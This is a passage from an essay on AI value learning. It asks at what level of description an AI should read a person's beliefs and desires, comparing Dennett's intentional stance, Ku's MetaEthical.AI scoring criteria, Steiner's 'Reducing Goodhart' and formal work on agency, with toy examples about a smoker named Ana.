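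The model also shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from desires. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at once and ending up in situation X. Otherwise, it ends up in situation Y without having succeeded. It cannot tell X from Y. Action A would bring another success in X, while action B would bring a first success in Y. Since one success is enough, the system should choose B. We could say that it knows it is probably in X but has nothing left to gain there, or that it believes it is in Y. Its behaviour from then on fits both descriptions.

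Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also look at a system's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting for reward in a world that one can only partly observe. Biehl and Virgo assign each internal state of a machine a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden conditions of an imagined world. The interpretation holds only if each input changes the machine's belief as Bayes' rule requires, and if the machine takes the best action in every state, given its belief and the reward.

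In their example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the world is in the first of two conditions. From state 0.5, one of the inputs moves the machine to 0.648. In the imagined world, the machine's action leaves a 45% chance of the first condition. The input then has a 90% chance of occurring in the first condition and a 40% chance in the second. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the first condition should be

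(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648,

which is where the machine went.

This is a kind of implementation map, because the beliefs have to change consistently with the machine's states. It can also coarse-grain, since several states may stand for the same belief. Looking inside therefore rules out some interpretations that behaviour alone would allow. But the goal is still part of the interpretation, and the machine need not contain anything that corresponds to the reward. A human brain would also be very unlikely to pass the tests, because they require exact use of Bayes' rule. And someone who uses internal states to choose between interpretations has already abandoned the claim that looking inside is a mistake.

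### What predictive gain can settle

Dennett argues that a reading is correct because of how much it helps us predict. The reading on which Ana wants only to do exactly what she does has the same fault as the story about the lectern, because nobody can state it without already knowing what she will do. The reading on which she wants to quit, but finds cigarettes hard to refuse in company, is short and predicts a great deal. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their model shows which readings are consistent but not which are better. Comparing the lengths of descriptions is one way to make Dennett's criterion precise.

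Predictive gain rules out silly readings, but it may not decide between sensible ones. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each interpret the same woman and bet on what she will do. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but each treats as noise some of what the other treats as pattern. Both do well overall, and when they disagree, each wins some of the bets. Neither finds anything in the results that would improve his reading.

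The disagreements can be serious. Brown might predict that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones that she will not. If Brown is right, Jones can put his failure down to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concluded that both patterns could be equally real, that no deeper fact would show which described Ella's real beliefs, and that the observer would have to choose between them.

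In 1981, Dennett had called the possibility of radically different readings of the same person practically negligible. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with coded messages, which are less likely to have two unrelated solutions the longer they are. That makes wild misreadings less of a worry, but two readings of Ana can still agree about nearly everything except smoking. Brown might think that she wants to quit and sometimes slips, while Jones thinks that she likes smoking with friends and only half means her resolutions. They might predict her equally well, but an AI that accepted Brown's reading would hide her cigarettes, and one that accepted Jones's would offer her a light. Dennett lets the observer choose between readings according to practical interests, whereas Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, would give Ana a say in how the AI models her.

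Ana might also reject the reading that best predicts her behaviour. If she slips every Wednesday, a model that includes a desire to smoke on Wednesdays may predict her behaviour better than one that treats each slip as noise. And Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly what people believe or want when they contradict or deceive themselves, which is when the AI's designers most need an answer.

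Asking Ana to be more precise might not help. Dennett observes that language often makes people state their desires more exactly than they hold them, as if a customer who ordered baked beans had to say how many. Once the customer has named a number, he has a reason to want that number. Perhaps Ana only vaguely wanted to smoke less until she announced on Sunday that she was quitting, and then had her word to keep. A utility function requires far more exact answers, so an AI that pressed Ana for them might create some of the desires it was trying to find.

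## The case for letting a formal criterion choose the level

Dennett lets the observer choose between two good readings of Ana, whereas June Ku would let a formula choose. In MetaEthical.AI, a project Ku released as computer code in 2019, the AI starts with a low-level causal model of the brain, considers the different ways of reading it as a decision algorithm, and accepts whichever reading scores best. Nobody tells the AI whether to look at ions, circuits, thoughts or the whole person.

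The main advantage of a formal criterion is that the designers do not have to know the right level in advance. A search over all possible groupings of brain states could also use fine groups where detail matters and coarse ones elsewhere. To find out whether Ana forgot the gum in her bag, for example, an AI needs a fairly detailed account of her memory but can ignore most of what her brain does to keep her upright. The same criterion would apply to everyone, so the designers could not pick a level for each person that gave the answer they liked.

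### From a causal model to a decision algorithm

The AI's input is what Ku calls a causal Markov model. "Markov" means that the present state of a system contains everything about its past that matters for what happens next, so a rule that gives the next state for each present state is enough to compute the brain's later states. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* explains that this model generates a causal model in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which also covers what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable.

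The AI then looks for a decision algorithm. Ku's version includes credences (degrees of belief), a utility function over outcomes in the world, and higher-order utility functions, which rank ways of valuing and deciding. The algorithm can output ordinary decisions about what to do, such as reaching for the packet, and higher-order decisions about what to value or how to decide. If Ana decided on Sunday to stop caring about cigarettes as well as to stop smoking them, her resolution would be partly higher-order.

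An implementation map *f* has to connect the brain to the algorithm so that *f(T(b)) = D(f(b))*. Letting the brain state *b* change under *T* and then mapping the result must give the same decision as mapping *b* first and then applying the algorithm *D*. In the discussion of Ku's *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), Ku says the project combines Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation with Dennett's intentional stance. On Ku's view, physical states that play the right role are real beliefs and desires.

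The AI also has to work out what the beliefs and desires are about. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* starts with sense data that refer only to their own occurrence, and builds other contents by combining them logically and causally. So the AI would at first attribute to Ana only thoughts about a patch of colour. It would attribute thoughts about a packet to her only if her reasoning made better sense as reasoning about whatever causes that patch. Later it would restate such thoughts in terms of events in the world, to compare Ana's preferences with her friend's.

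### The four scored qualities

Many decision algorithms could pass the two-route test for the same brain, so Ku adds four qualities and picks the algorithm that does best on them overall.

The algorithm should compress the brain's rule for getting from one state to the next into a much shorter description. It should be probabilistically coherent, with credences that obey the laws of probability and fit the causal models the brain represents. It should be instrumentally rational, choosing what its utility functions, including the higher-order ones, favour given its credences. Finally, it should be ambitious, explaining as much of the brain as possible.

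Coherence and rationality make up most of what philosophers call charity, which means interpreting people so that their thoughts and actions mostly make sense. Ku's criterion is less strict than Biehl and Virgo's tests, because an algorithm with some incoherent beliefs can still rank first if the alternatives are worse.

### A brain with sixteen states

A toy brain with 16 states shows how each quality affects the level. Each state is labeled with four binary digits. The first is 1 when the brain registers a packet of cigarettes, the second when it reaches, and the third when a resolution to quit is active. The fourth covers everything else.

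The packet signal switches on and off at every step. The brain reaches if it registered a packet a moment earlier, whether or not the resolution was active. The next value of the third digit depends on the first three digits, and the next value of the fourth depends on all four.

Listing the next state for each of the 16 states takes 16 × 4 = 64 bits. Suppose the AI groups the states by their first two digits, which gives four groups. Assigning each state to a group takes 16 × 2 = 32 bits, and listing the group that follows each one takes 4 × 2 = 8 bits, for a total of 40. Grouping by the first digit alone gives two groups and takes 16 + 2 = 18 bits.

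Both groupings pass the two-route test. Grouping by the second digit alone would also take 18 bits, but it fails the test because a brain that is not reaching now may or may not reach next, depending on whether it has registered a packet.

If only compression counted, the AI would choose two groups over four, and one group over two, since a description in which the brain is always in the same state takes no bits. Such a description also explains nothing, so Ku needs ambition to offset compression.

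Which reading scores best depends on how much weight ambition gets. Suppose a reading earns *w* points for each digit of the next state that it predicts, and loses one point for each bit it takes. If the AI has to store the map as a list, the single group scores best when *w* is below 16 and the full table scores best when *w* is above 16, so the middle readings never win.

This changes when the map follows a short rule, such as "read the first two digits". Suppose a rule takes 4 bits for each digit it reads, and the AI can find some label for the fourth digit too.

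| Groups | What the reading distinguishes | Bits with the map as a list | Bits with the map as a rule | Digits predicted | Best, with a rule, when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | below 6 |
| 2 | packet | 18 | 6 | 1 | 6 to 10 |
| 4 | packet, reaching | 40 | 16 | 2 | 10 to 20 |
| 8 | packet, reaching, resolution | 72 | 36 | 3 | 20 to 28 |
| 16 | everything (full table, no map) | 64 | 64 | 4 | above 28 |

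The criterion selects a middle level only if that level's grouping is easy to state, and which middle level it selects depends on the weight. With *w* = 15, the AI concludes that this brain registers packets and reaches for them. With *w* = 22, it concludes that the brain also notices the resolution.

A reward for rationality can make the AI choose the coarser reading instead. At *w* = 22, the eight-group reading scores 30 and the four-group reading scores 28. In the eight-group reading, the brain has an active wish to quit but reaches for the packet anyway, which is irrational. In the four-group reading, it just wants cigarettes and reaches when it thinks there are some. If the irrationality lowers the eight-group reading's score by more than 2 points, the AI chooses the four-group reading, and its account of what this brain wants no longer includes the wish to quit.

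Coherence works similarly for beliefs. Suppose the AI mistook the third digit for a belief that there is no packet. On that reading, the brain would sometimes be certain both that there is a packet and that there isn't. The AI could avoid the penalty by ignoring that digit, which makes the reading coarser, or by labeling it better.

These points are invented, and Ku's summary lists the four qualities without giving their relative weights. But any program that picks a single winner has to combine the scores somehow.

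### From the algorithm to Ana's values

Ku wants the AI to use what the summary calls the brain's rational utility function, rather than the utility function in the winning algorithm as it stands. The rational utility function is the one Ana's decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions by its own higher-order standards, without unrelated distortions of its values. The AI then combines different people's rational utility functions into a compromise.

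A reader of the summary asked how the AI could tell a distortion from a value, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in someone's values that does not come from satisfying her own higher-order criteria. Noise, biases and mere associations are the expected examples. If Ana came to like smoking only because her friends smoke when they are having fun, her liking is probably a distortion, unless her own standards approve of picking up tastes that way.

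Ku first tried to extract these standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. In the final specification, the AI simulates all the ways Ana might continue from her present state and combines the resulting utility functions. Continuations get more weight if they are more likely, if they better satisfy her higher-order criteria, and if they preserve what Ku calls agential identity, so that the resulting values are not a stranger's.

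Ku's proposal is therefore closer to Christiano's than Ku's objection suggests. Both would simulate people changing their minds, but Christiano lets the simulated Ana decide what to write down, while Ku's AI decides how much each version of her counts.

Another reader pointed out that Ku's utility functions only ranked outcomes, which is not enough to guide choices under risk. Ku agreed and said the functions would probably have to rank gambles as well.

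### Goals as hypotheses

Other researchers have proposed formal criteria relevant to the same choice. Effective information measures how precisely causes at a given level determine their effects. Two other criteria use Bayes' theorem to calculate an answer to Dennett's question about prediction.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, asks what a pattern of cells in a grid like the Game of Life wants. His answer treats each possible utility function *u* as a hypothesis that explains why the structure *s* is there:

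*P(u | s)* = *P(s | u)* × *P(u)* / *P(s)*.

Here *P(s | u)* is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise *u* would have put that structure there. *P(u)* is the plausibility of the goal before looking at the structure, and it is higher for simpler goals. Oesterheld takes this preference for simplicity from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which each extra bit of description roughly halves a hypothesis's starting probability.

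This formula handles some awkward cases well. Almost any structure increases entropy, or disorder, so an agent that wanted more entropy would be very unlikely to choose this particular one. The formula therefore gives little support to the idea that the structure wants disorder.

A formal criterion also counts against the reading on which Ana wants only to do exactly what she does. Suppose that goal would make her certain to turn out as she has, while a wish to quit would lead to the same outcome only one time in a thousand. If the first goal takes 30 more bits to describe, it starts out about a billion times less probable. The wish to quit is then roughly a million times more probable overall.

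Oesterheld adds up the possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, and calls the result the structure's expected utility, whereas Ku looks for a single best reading. Oesterheld stresses that there is no actual utility function behind this sum, only the structure and our way of interpreting it.

Oesterheld also doesn't choose which structures count. His sum covers every finite set of cells at every moment, and he relies on meaningless structures getting a constant utility function, which is equivalent to having no preferences. Applied to people, this means Ana on Sunday and Ana on Wednesday would each get a utility function, and so would half of her brain. This avoids picking a level, but it counts overlapping parts of her many times. Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the total.

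### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether a system's behaviour is easier to explain by a goal or by a mechanical rule. A device, in their terms, is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is something that pursues a goal, perhaps with mistakes. They give the two kinds of explanation equal odds to start with, and then see how probable each makes the observed behaviour:

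*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device)),

where *M* is the probability of the behaviour, averaged over all the agents or all the devices under consideration.

A falling stone could be described as an agent that wants to reach the ground, but that does not explain why it falls along a parabola. Describing a thermostat as an agent is about as easy as describing it as a mechanism. The network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position. But a mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short.

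One test of the method used a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while under the agent explanation it was heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one, and when it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by over 900 to one.

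Two of the other tests are closer to Ana's case. In one, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. The odds still favored the agent explanation by nearly 100,000 to one, so a system can make many mistakes and still count as having a goal.

In another, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. The device explanation scored higher if agents had to keep the same goal, but the agent explanation scored much higher if they could occasionally switch.

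An AI that allowed for mistakes but not changes of goal would conclude that Ana slipped on Wednesday evening, but one that allowed for both might conclude that she had changed her mind. The calculation can compare explanations that the designers put in, but in this experiment their decision to include changes of goal reversed the result.

Orseau and colleagues describe their definition of agency as relative because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power. Their method also uses only behavioural evidence, and it answers a narrower question than Ku's. It can show that treating Ana as having goals is worthwhile, but it does not identify the brain states that carry those goals.

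### Does the criterion assume that people are rational?

Ku's criterion favours readings on which people act rationally, though people often do not. The grid experiments show that a preference for rational explanations need not rule out mistakes. If making someone look rational requires attributing a long list of strange desires to her, compression will favour a simpler reading on which she sometimes errs.

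The trouble comes from mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose that for 52 weeks Ana smokes every Wednesday and on no other day. If the AI treats the cigarettes as random slips, at a rate of one day in seven, it needs about 215 bits to record which days she smoked. Mentioning Wednesdays in the reading saves most of those bits.

If Ana smokes on Wednesdays, she may want to smoke on those days, or she may want to quit and fail on those days. The two readings are about equally short and predict the same smoking, so simplicity does not separate them. A criterion that rewards rationality favours the first reading, however much Ana regrets smoking on Thursday.

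In a discussion of consciousness, Ku defended charity, arguing that if we can interpret someone as either nearly always wrong or often right, we need a compelling reason to choose the first. This is sensible for beliefs in general, because someone who was wrong about almost everything could hardly get through the day. The argument gives less support to a reward that applies to each mistake, since Ana can be right about nearly everything and still make a mistake once a week.

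A better reply is that, on Ku's theory, Ana's desires at the moment of acting count for little unless they meet the standards she appeals to when she reflects. Even if the AI decides that she wants to smoke on Wednesdays, it may also find that she wants not to want this. The rational utility function would then leave the craving out.

This helps a lot if Ana's higher-order standards are clear, but the AI finds those standards by the same scoring method. A reading in which she approves of smoking on Wednesdays makes her look more consistent than one in which her standards conflict with her desires. The AI will reject the first reading only if explaining her regrets, and the gum she buys, without that conflict worsens the score enough.

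A commenter under *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* praised Ku's approach as a way to get one idealised utility function from a brain's competing, inconsistent imperatives. But if the imperatives are inconsistent, the tidiest account of Ana will be partly wrong about how she is now. That error may be acceptable in a description of what she would want after reflection, but it is a reason for caution in treating the account as a reading of her present brain.

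### Can anyone compute it?

The ideal measure of compression is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. No program can calculate this in general. We can always find some program that produces the thing, and its length is an upper limit, but a shorter program may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever stop. In the toy brain, the list described the grouping in 40 bits and the rule described the same grouping in 16, so an AI that missed the rule would have ranked the readings differently.

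In the discussion of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku says this is the only part of the code known to be uncomputable, and that a finite approximation could replace it. The rest should be computable, though its complexity may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". Ku had automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, and noted that code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on real computers.

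Ku calls the project "AIXI for Friendliness", after a theoretical agent that makes ideal use of unlimited computing power. Such a definition can be useful even if nobody can run it. When Steiner suggested inferring preferences from many kinds of data about people, Ku replied that a practical AI could do so with rough methods, without reading brains directly. The AI would still need an accurate idea of what it was trying to estimate.

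I find this a good answer to the charge that the theory is impractical. But it does not show that a rough version would give roughly the right values, because a small error in the scores can change which reading is selected, as it does in the toy brain.

### Who sets the weights?

The choice of weights is a more serious problem because more computing power would not remove it. Someone who sets *w* at 15 instead of 22 has chosen a level almost as surely as someone who tells the AI to ignore resolutions, though the choice is harder to notice.

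Orseau and colleagues note that if a scoring method penalises devices for the time they take to compute but does not penalise agents for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goal. This is a reasonable repair, but they chose it because they already had a view about how many things should count as agents. Oesterheld says that his starting probabilities are subjective.

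Even the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Translating between two programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when there is enough data to separate the hypotheses. But the hypotheses "she wants to smoke on Wednesdays" and "she slips on Wednesdays" may differ in length by only a few bits and predict the same behaviour, so more data would never outweigh the choice of language.

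A defender could reply that there is a natural value for the weight *w*. If the AI must be able to recover the whole table for the toy brain, predicting one digit in all 16 states saves it 16 bits, so *w* should be 16. The four-group reading then scores best, and the AI can describe the entire brain in 48 bits instead of 64. This combines compression and ambition into a single quantity, so nobody has to choose how to weigh one against the other.

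The same approach can penalise some irrationality, as Orseau and colleagues do, because unexpected mistakes make behaviour harder to predict. But once a reading predicts Ana's slips, they add no bits, so any further penalty for irrationality has to come from somewhere else. The approach also favours the four-group reading over the eight-group one by 4 bits, so the AI would overlook the resolution in the toy brain even without a reward for rationality. Saving bits is a good reason to leave a detail out of a description of a brain, but that detail may be the one the brain's owner cares about most.

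Ku has described the work as a scaffold and suggested that people who disagree with one component might replace it with a different philosophical theory. The scoring rule would be an obvious component to replace. Because it is written as code, critics can at least change a weight and see whether Ana's resolution survives.

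## The case for letting people say how they should be modelled

Ana has no say in how Ku's formula weighs one reading of her against another. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five online posts, Steiner argues that she should have one. He starts from the idea that people are physical systems and that their preferences are parts of the models we build to understand them. An AI therefore has to choose a model of Ana before it can infer what she wants, and Steiner thinks it should choose by learning how she wants to be modelled.

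One of his examples is close to Ana's case. Two observers can agree on every fact about a reluctant addict, yet one says that he wants heroin and the other says that he doesn't. If the facts allow both descriptions, we have to use somebody's standards to choose between them. The best argument for Steiner's view is that we have more reason to use the addict's standards than a programmer's.

### Why several models can be acceptable

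As Steiner said in the short talk *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, nobody's preferences are written in computer code on the inside of their skull. To infer them, an AI has to make several decisions, each of which can change the result: what counts as part of the person, how to get from observations to preferences, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend their preferences to new situations.

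One reader objected that this shows only that the right values are hard to find, not that they don't exist. But in *Goodhart*, the last post of the series, Steiner makes the stronger claim that even the exact state of his brain would leave room for different conclusions about what he wants. If so, several models of a person can be acceptable at once, and an AI should not treat them as competing guesses about a single hidden truth.

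Suppose an AI has ten models of Ana's taste in food. Nine give a strange new meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000 out of 10. If exactly one model is true and each is equally likely, the meal's expected score is 101.8, so the AI should serve it instead of a meal that all ten models score at 10. Steiner would rather the AI avoided situations in which reasonable models of him disagree so much. An AI that believed in one true model could also distrust a score of 1,000, but only because the tenth model might be inaccurate. Steiner's caution would apply even if all ten models predicted Ana's behaviour equally well.

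The series takes its name from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure that tracks what people want often stops doing so once someone tries hard to maximise it. The usual version compares the measure with people's true values. In Steiner's version, making the world extremely good according to one interpretation of people's values is often bad according to other interpretations.

Another commenter argued that if there is no fact about what someone wants overall, there is no fact about whether an AI is aligned with them, and so no alignment problem. Steiner can reply that an AI can still fail by people's own standards. It might model them in ways they disapprove of, or settle conflicts between their preferences in ways they dislike. It might also change the world so much that it no longer makes sense to describe them as having preferences.

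People already use different levels of description for different preferences. When Steiner says he likes dancing, he is thinking of a day divided into activities, such as playing computer games or taking the bus. When he says he likes the taste of sugar, he is thinking of sensations that last a few seconds. An AI that combined these preferences badly might keep him at home eating sugar, although he finds it obvious that he should sometimes go dancing.

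Even the most detailed model of him would not solve this problem, because it might imply that he wanted whatever he did, or that he wanted to obey the laws of physics. So he has a preference about which descriptions of him should count, and the AI needs to learn it before it can act on his other preferences.

### A better explanation for whom?

Steiner put a version of this view to Ku in the discussion of Ku's 2021 talk on MetaEthical.AI. He suggested thinking of preferences as part of our model of a person rather than something in the person. Ku suspected that Steiner doubted whether beliefs and desires were real, perhaps because Steiner thought only microscopic physical states exist. Ku is a functionalist and doesn't share that doubt, because functionalists count physical states that play the right role as real beliefs and desires.

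Steiner thought they didn't disagree much, but he asked what "the right role" meant. A simple thermostat opens or closes a switch as the temperature changes. To say what its goal is, we have to know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, an AI that first met a human wired up to feel constant pleasure might conclude that people value pleasant brain states. If it first met our distant ancestors, it might conclude that people value nutritious food and healthy babies, although the brains would be nearly the same in both cases.

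Ku replied that a brain's thoughts are about the outside world, not just its own sensations, when reading them that way better explains what the brain does.

Steiner agreed, but said his point was different. He imagined Laplace's demon, a being that knows the exact physical state of the world and can calculate everything that will happen. Like Dennett's Martians, it could predict which button someone would press without using the ideas of wanting and believing. It would predict this better than a psychologist, along with microscopic details of the brain that psychology leaves out. Steiner therefore asked for whom Ku's explanation was better. If somebody built the demon, he would want to tell it to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality", meaning his standards for what counts as a belief or a desire.

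Ku and Steiner disagree less than they seem to. Neither treats Ana's wish to quit as a fiction, and Ku's AI, like the demon, would look for her beliefs and desires only if its designers told it to. They disagree about what the designers should tell it. Ku would specify in advance what makes one explanation better than another, using the same standard for everyone. Steiner thinks which explanation is better depends on who is explaining and why, so he wants the AI to take the standard from the person it is modelling.

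Ku gives weight to Ana's own standards, but the AI applies them only after the formula has chosen a reading of her brain, which can be too late. In the toy brain with sixteen states, under some weights the formula chose a reading that left out the resolution to quit, so no later step could have restored it. Steiner would let Ana's standards affect the choice of reading, which seems an improvement.

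Ku's approach is much easier to state precisely, though. One commenter on Steiner's ideas pointed out that the economic value of a nail is fairly complicated, but the competitive market that sets its price has a simple mathematical description. Similarly, there may be a simple rule for finding people's values, even if the values are complicated. The comparison is only suggestive, because buyers and sellers bring their preferences to a market, whereas Ku's rule has to find the preferences first.

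### The accurate model and the endorsed model

Steiner distinguishes the AI's most accurate model of the world, which is best for making plans, from the model that best fits people's opinions about how to describe their preferences. So in his view, the AI doesn't have to believe everything Ana says about herself.

The AI could use both models of Ana. It should use the accurate one to predict Wednesday evening, when she will probably reach for the packet. If it relied on her image of herself as a non-smoker, it might see no harm in leaving cigarettes on the table. But it should use the model she endorses to decide whether reaching for the packet expresses a preference it should satisfy.

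Steiner has also remarked that a model can have too few or too many steps between desire and behaviour. If the AI treats survey answers as direct reports of what people want, its model has too few, because people find it hard to use a scale consistently when some things matter thousands of times more to them than others. They may not notice the problem, so the AI would need to learn about it from other kinds of data. A model with too many steps may predict the world correctly but contain nothing that anyone could identify as the person's desires.

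The model "Ana wants whatever she says she wants" has too few steps to explain what happened on Wednesday, and a simulation of every ion channel in her brain has too many. This favours a level in between, such as a cognitive model, but it does not identify a single level, because different models can be both reasonably accurate and easy to interpret.

### Agents and frames

Work on a more basic question, whether a system is an agent at all, supports Steiner's claim that people's preferences depend on a choice of model. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the answer always depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of prior decisions about what to count. They adapt four conditions for agency from earlier work by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and others, and argue that each depends on such a decision.

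An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, Ana's craving would count as hers if the AI drew the boundary around her whole body, but as an obstacle in her environment if it drew the boundary around only the part of her that makes plans.

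An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to meet this condition, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. But a test for this has to use some set of causal variables, and different sets can give different results.

The agent must also have a goal. But a rock could count as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock, like Dennett's lectern, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

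Finally, an agent must adapt to what happens to it. A machine that turns left at a red light and right at a green one adapts in the sense that its movements depend on the light, but its rule for responding never changes. Whether it counts as adaptive depends on which changes we are looking for.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a precise definition of a frame to later work. They also acknowledge that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They mention the option of choosing whichever frame predicts or explains the most, which would lead back to Dennett's view. Their examples don't fully support calling the choice of frame arbitrary, because a person with a stick can have more than one reasonable boundary without every boundary being equally reasonable.

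Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, show in more detail how the choice of variables matters. They define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. In their simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares and chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so by choosing right the mouse gets it with probability

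0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, choosing left becomes the better policy. A mouse that learns about the change and switches sides counts as an agent, but a rock blocking a pipe does not, because it would stay the same if the pipe became wider.

Further experiments can separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adjusting to how slippery the ice was, which would show that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

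But if the experimenters leave out the variable that an agent ultimately cares about, the method treats its direct causes as the goal. Suppose Ana wants to quit smoking only for her health, and the AI's variables include her cigarettes but not her health. The AI would conclude that she wants to avoid cigarettes for its own sake.

The level of detail matters too. Kenton and colleagues apply their method to an actor-critic program, which has the same two parts that Hayden and Niv discuss, and get two accurate descriptions. The more detailed description has two agents. The actor aims to choose an action that the critic rates highly, and the critic aims to match its ratings to the rewards that follow. The description with fewer variables has a single agent that aims to influence the reward.

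If part of Ana's brain works like this program, the AI could attribute one set of goals to her and another to parts of her brain. She would probably recognise a wish for something rewarding as her own, but she is unlikely to recognise a wish to make her predictions of reward more accurate. Steiner could use this as a reason to ask her how she should be modelled.

Some of the dependence on frames is easier to remove. Kenton and colleagues' method distinguishes ordinary variables from "mechanism" variables, which set how the ordinary ones depend on each other. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that one can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that the method finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper's own definition avoids this problem by using ordinary causal models, and measures how well one can predict a variable by assuming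 that it maximises a given utility function. Someone still has to choose the variables and the utility function.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They think it is just as difficult to tell a goal from a more detailed version of it by looking inside the system.

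*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) is more optimistic about studying internal mechanisms. It argues that researchers should define agency by the mechanisms that produce behaviour, because behaviour alone can be misleading. Evidence about mechanisms would exclude some models of Ana. However, Kenton and colleagues knew the whole mechanism of the actor-critic program and still found two accurate descriptions of it.

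### Is the view circular?

Any wish Ana has about how the AI should model her is itself a preference, so the AI has to read it at some level of description, using a model she has not yet approved.

Steiner's talk shows how much the reading can matter. Saying that a smoker wants to quit might mean that she would take a pill that stopped her from smoking, or that she has certain feelings and ways of talking. It could also mean that, if she were helping to train a very powerful AI, she would change its code so that it didn't count smoking among her real preferences. Steiner thinks these meanings share a pattern but no essence. A smoker named Ana might talk like someone who wants to quit and be willing to change the code, but refuse the pill because she distrusts it. An AI that tested only whether she would take the pill would conclude that she doesn't want to quit.

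She may also have a view about which test the AI should use, another about how it should find out that view, and so on without end. One response is to look for standards that meet their own criteria, since the same mind produces all of them. Steiner prefers to treat each higher level as a correction to the one below, hoping that the corrections quickly become too small to matter.

Steiner responds to the charge of circularity by arguing that the self-reference is acceptable. An AI that learns values has to start from some assumption, and even deciding to learn humans' values rather than evolution's is a choice about whose preferences to infer. If every method needs normative assumptions, as Armstrong argues, Steiner's is no worse than the others for needing them.

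*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) describes a related regress. If an outside agent has to define the boundary between a system and its environment, something else has to define that agent's boundary, and so on. One way out is for a system to determine its own boundary. This somewhat supports letting Ana decide what counts as part of her, but the AI would still have to interpret her decision.

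The self-reference would be harmless if the AI's reading settled on the same answer whichever level it started from. Suppose the AI reads Ana at some level, finds out which level she wants to be modelled at, and moves to that level. It repeats this until the level stops changing. If *g(L)* is the level Ana endorses when the AI reads her at level *L*, the AI stops when *g(L)* = *L*.

This works well for the nicotine gum that Ana forgot in her bag. If the AI starts at the intentional level, it learns that she would have taken the gum if she had remembered it, and that she doesn't want the AI to treat forgetting as a choice. To respect that wish, the AI has to know when she has forgotten something, so it moves to the cognitive level, where it can model her memory. It finds the same wish there, so it stops.

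If the AI starts at the circuit level, it might find that her value signal is higher for the gum than for a cigarette whenever she thinks of both. The signal might also be high for a plan for the AI to remind her when she forgets the gum. The AI again needs a model of her memory, so it ends up at the cognitive level here too.

Now suppose Ana remembers the gum on Wednesday but wants a cigarette anyway. An AI that starts at the intentional level looks at what she says, what she regrets, and her request that her friend keep the packet out of sight. It concludes that she wants it to treat her craving as a temptation and her resolution as her real preference. It can model her this way at the intentional level, so it stays there.

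An AI that starts at the circuit level treats the option with the higher value signal as the one she wants. To find out how she wants to be modelled, it compares her signals when she considers two options, being modelled by her resolutions or by her value signals. She mostly thinks about cigarettes when she craves one, and being modelled by her value signals would get her one, so the signal for that option might be higher on 80 occasions out of 100. The AI concludes that she wants to be modelled by her value signals, and it stays at the circuit level. Both levels satisfy *g(L)* = *L*, so whether the AI counts her craving as a real preference depends on the level where it starts.

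These cases are invented, but they suggest when to expect trouble. Ana gains nothing by forgetting the gum, so every reading of her supports a model that corrects for her forgetting. With the craving, the AI starts from a level of description that already favours one side of her conflict, then uses that level to interpret the wish that was supposed to settle the conflict.

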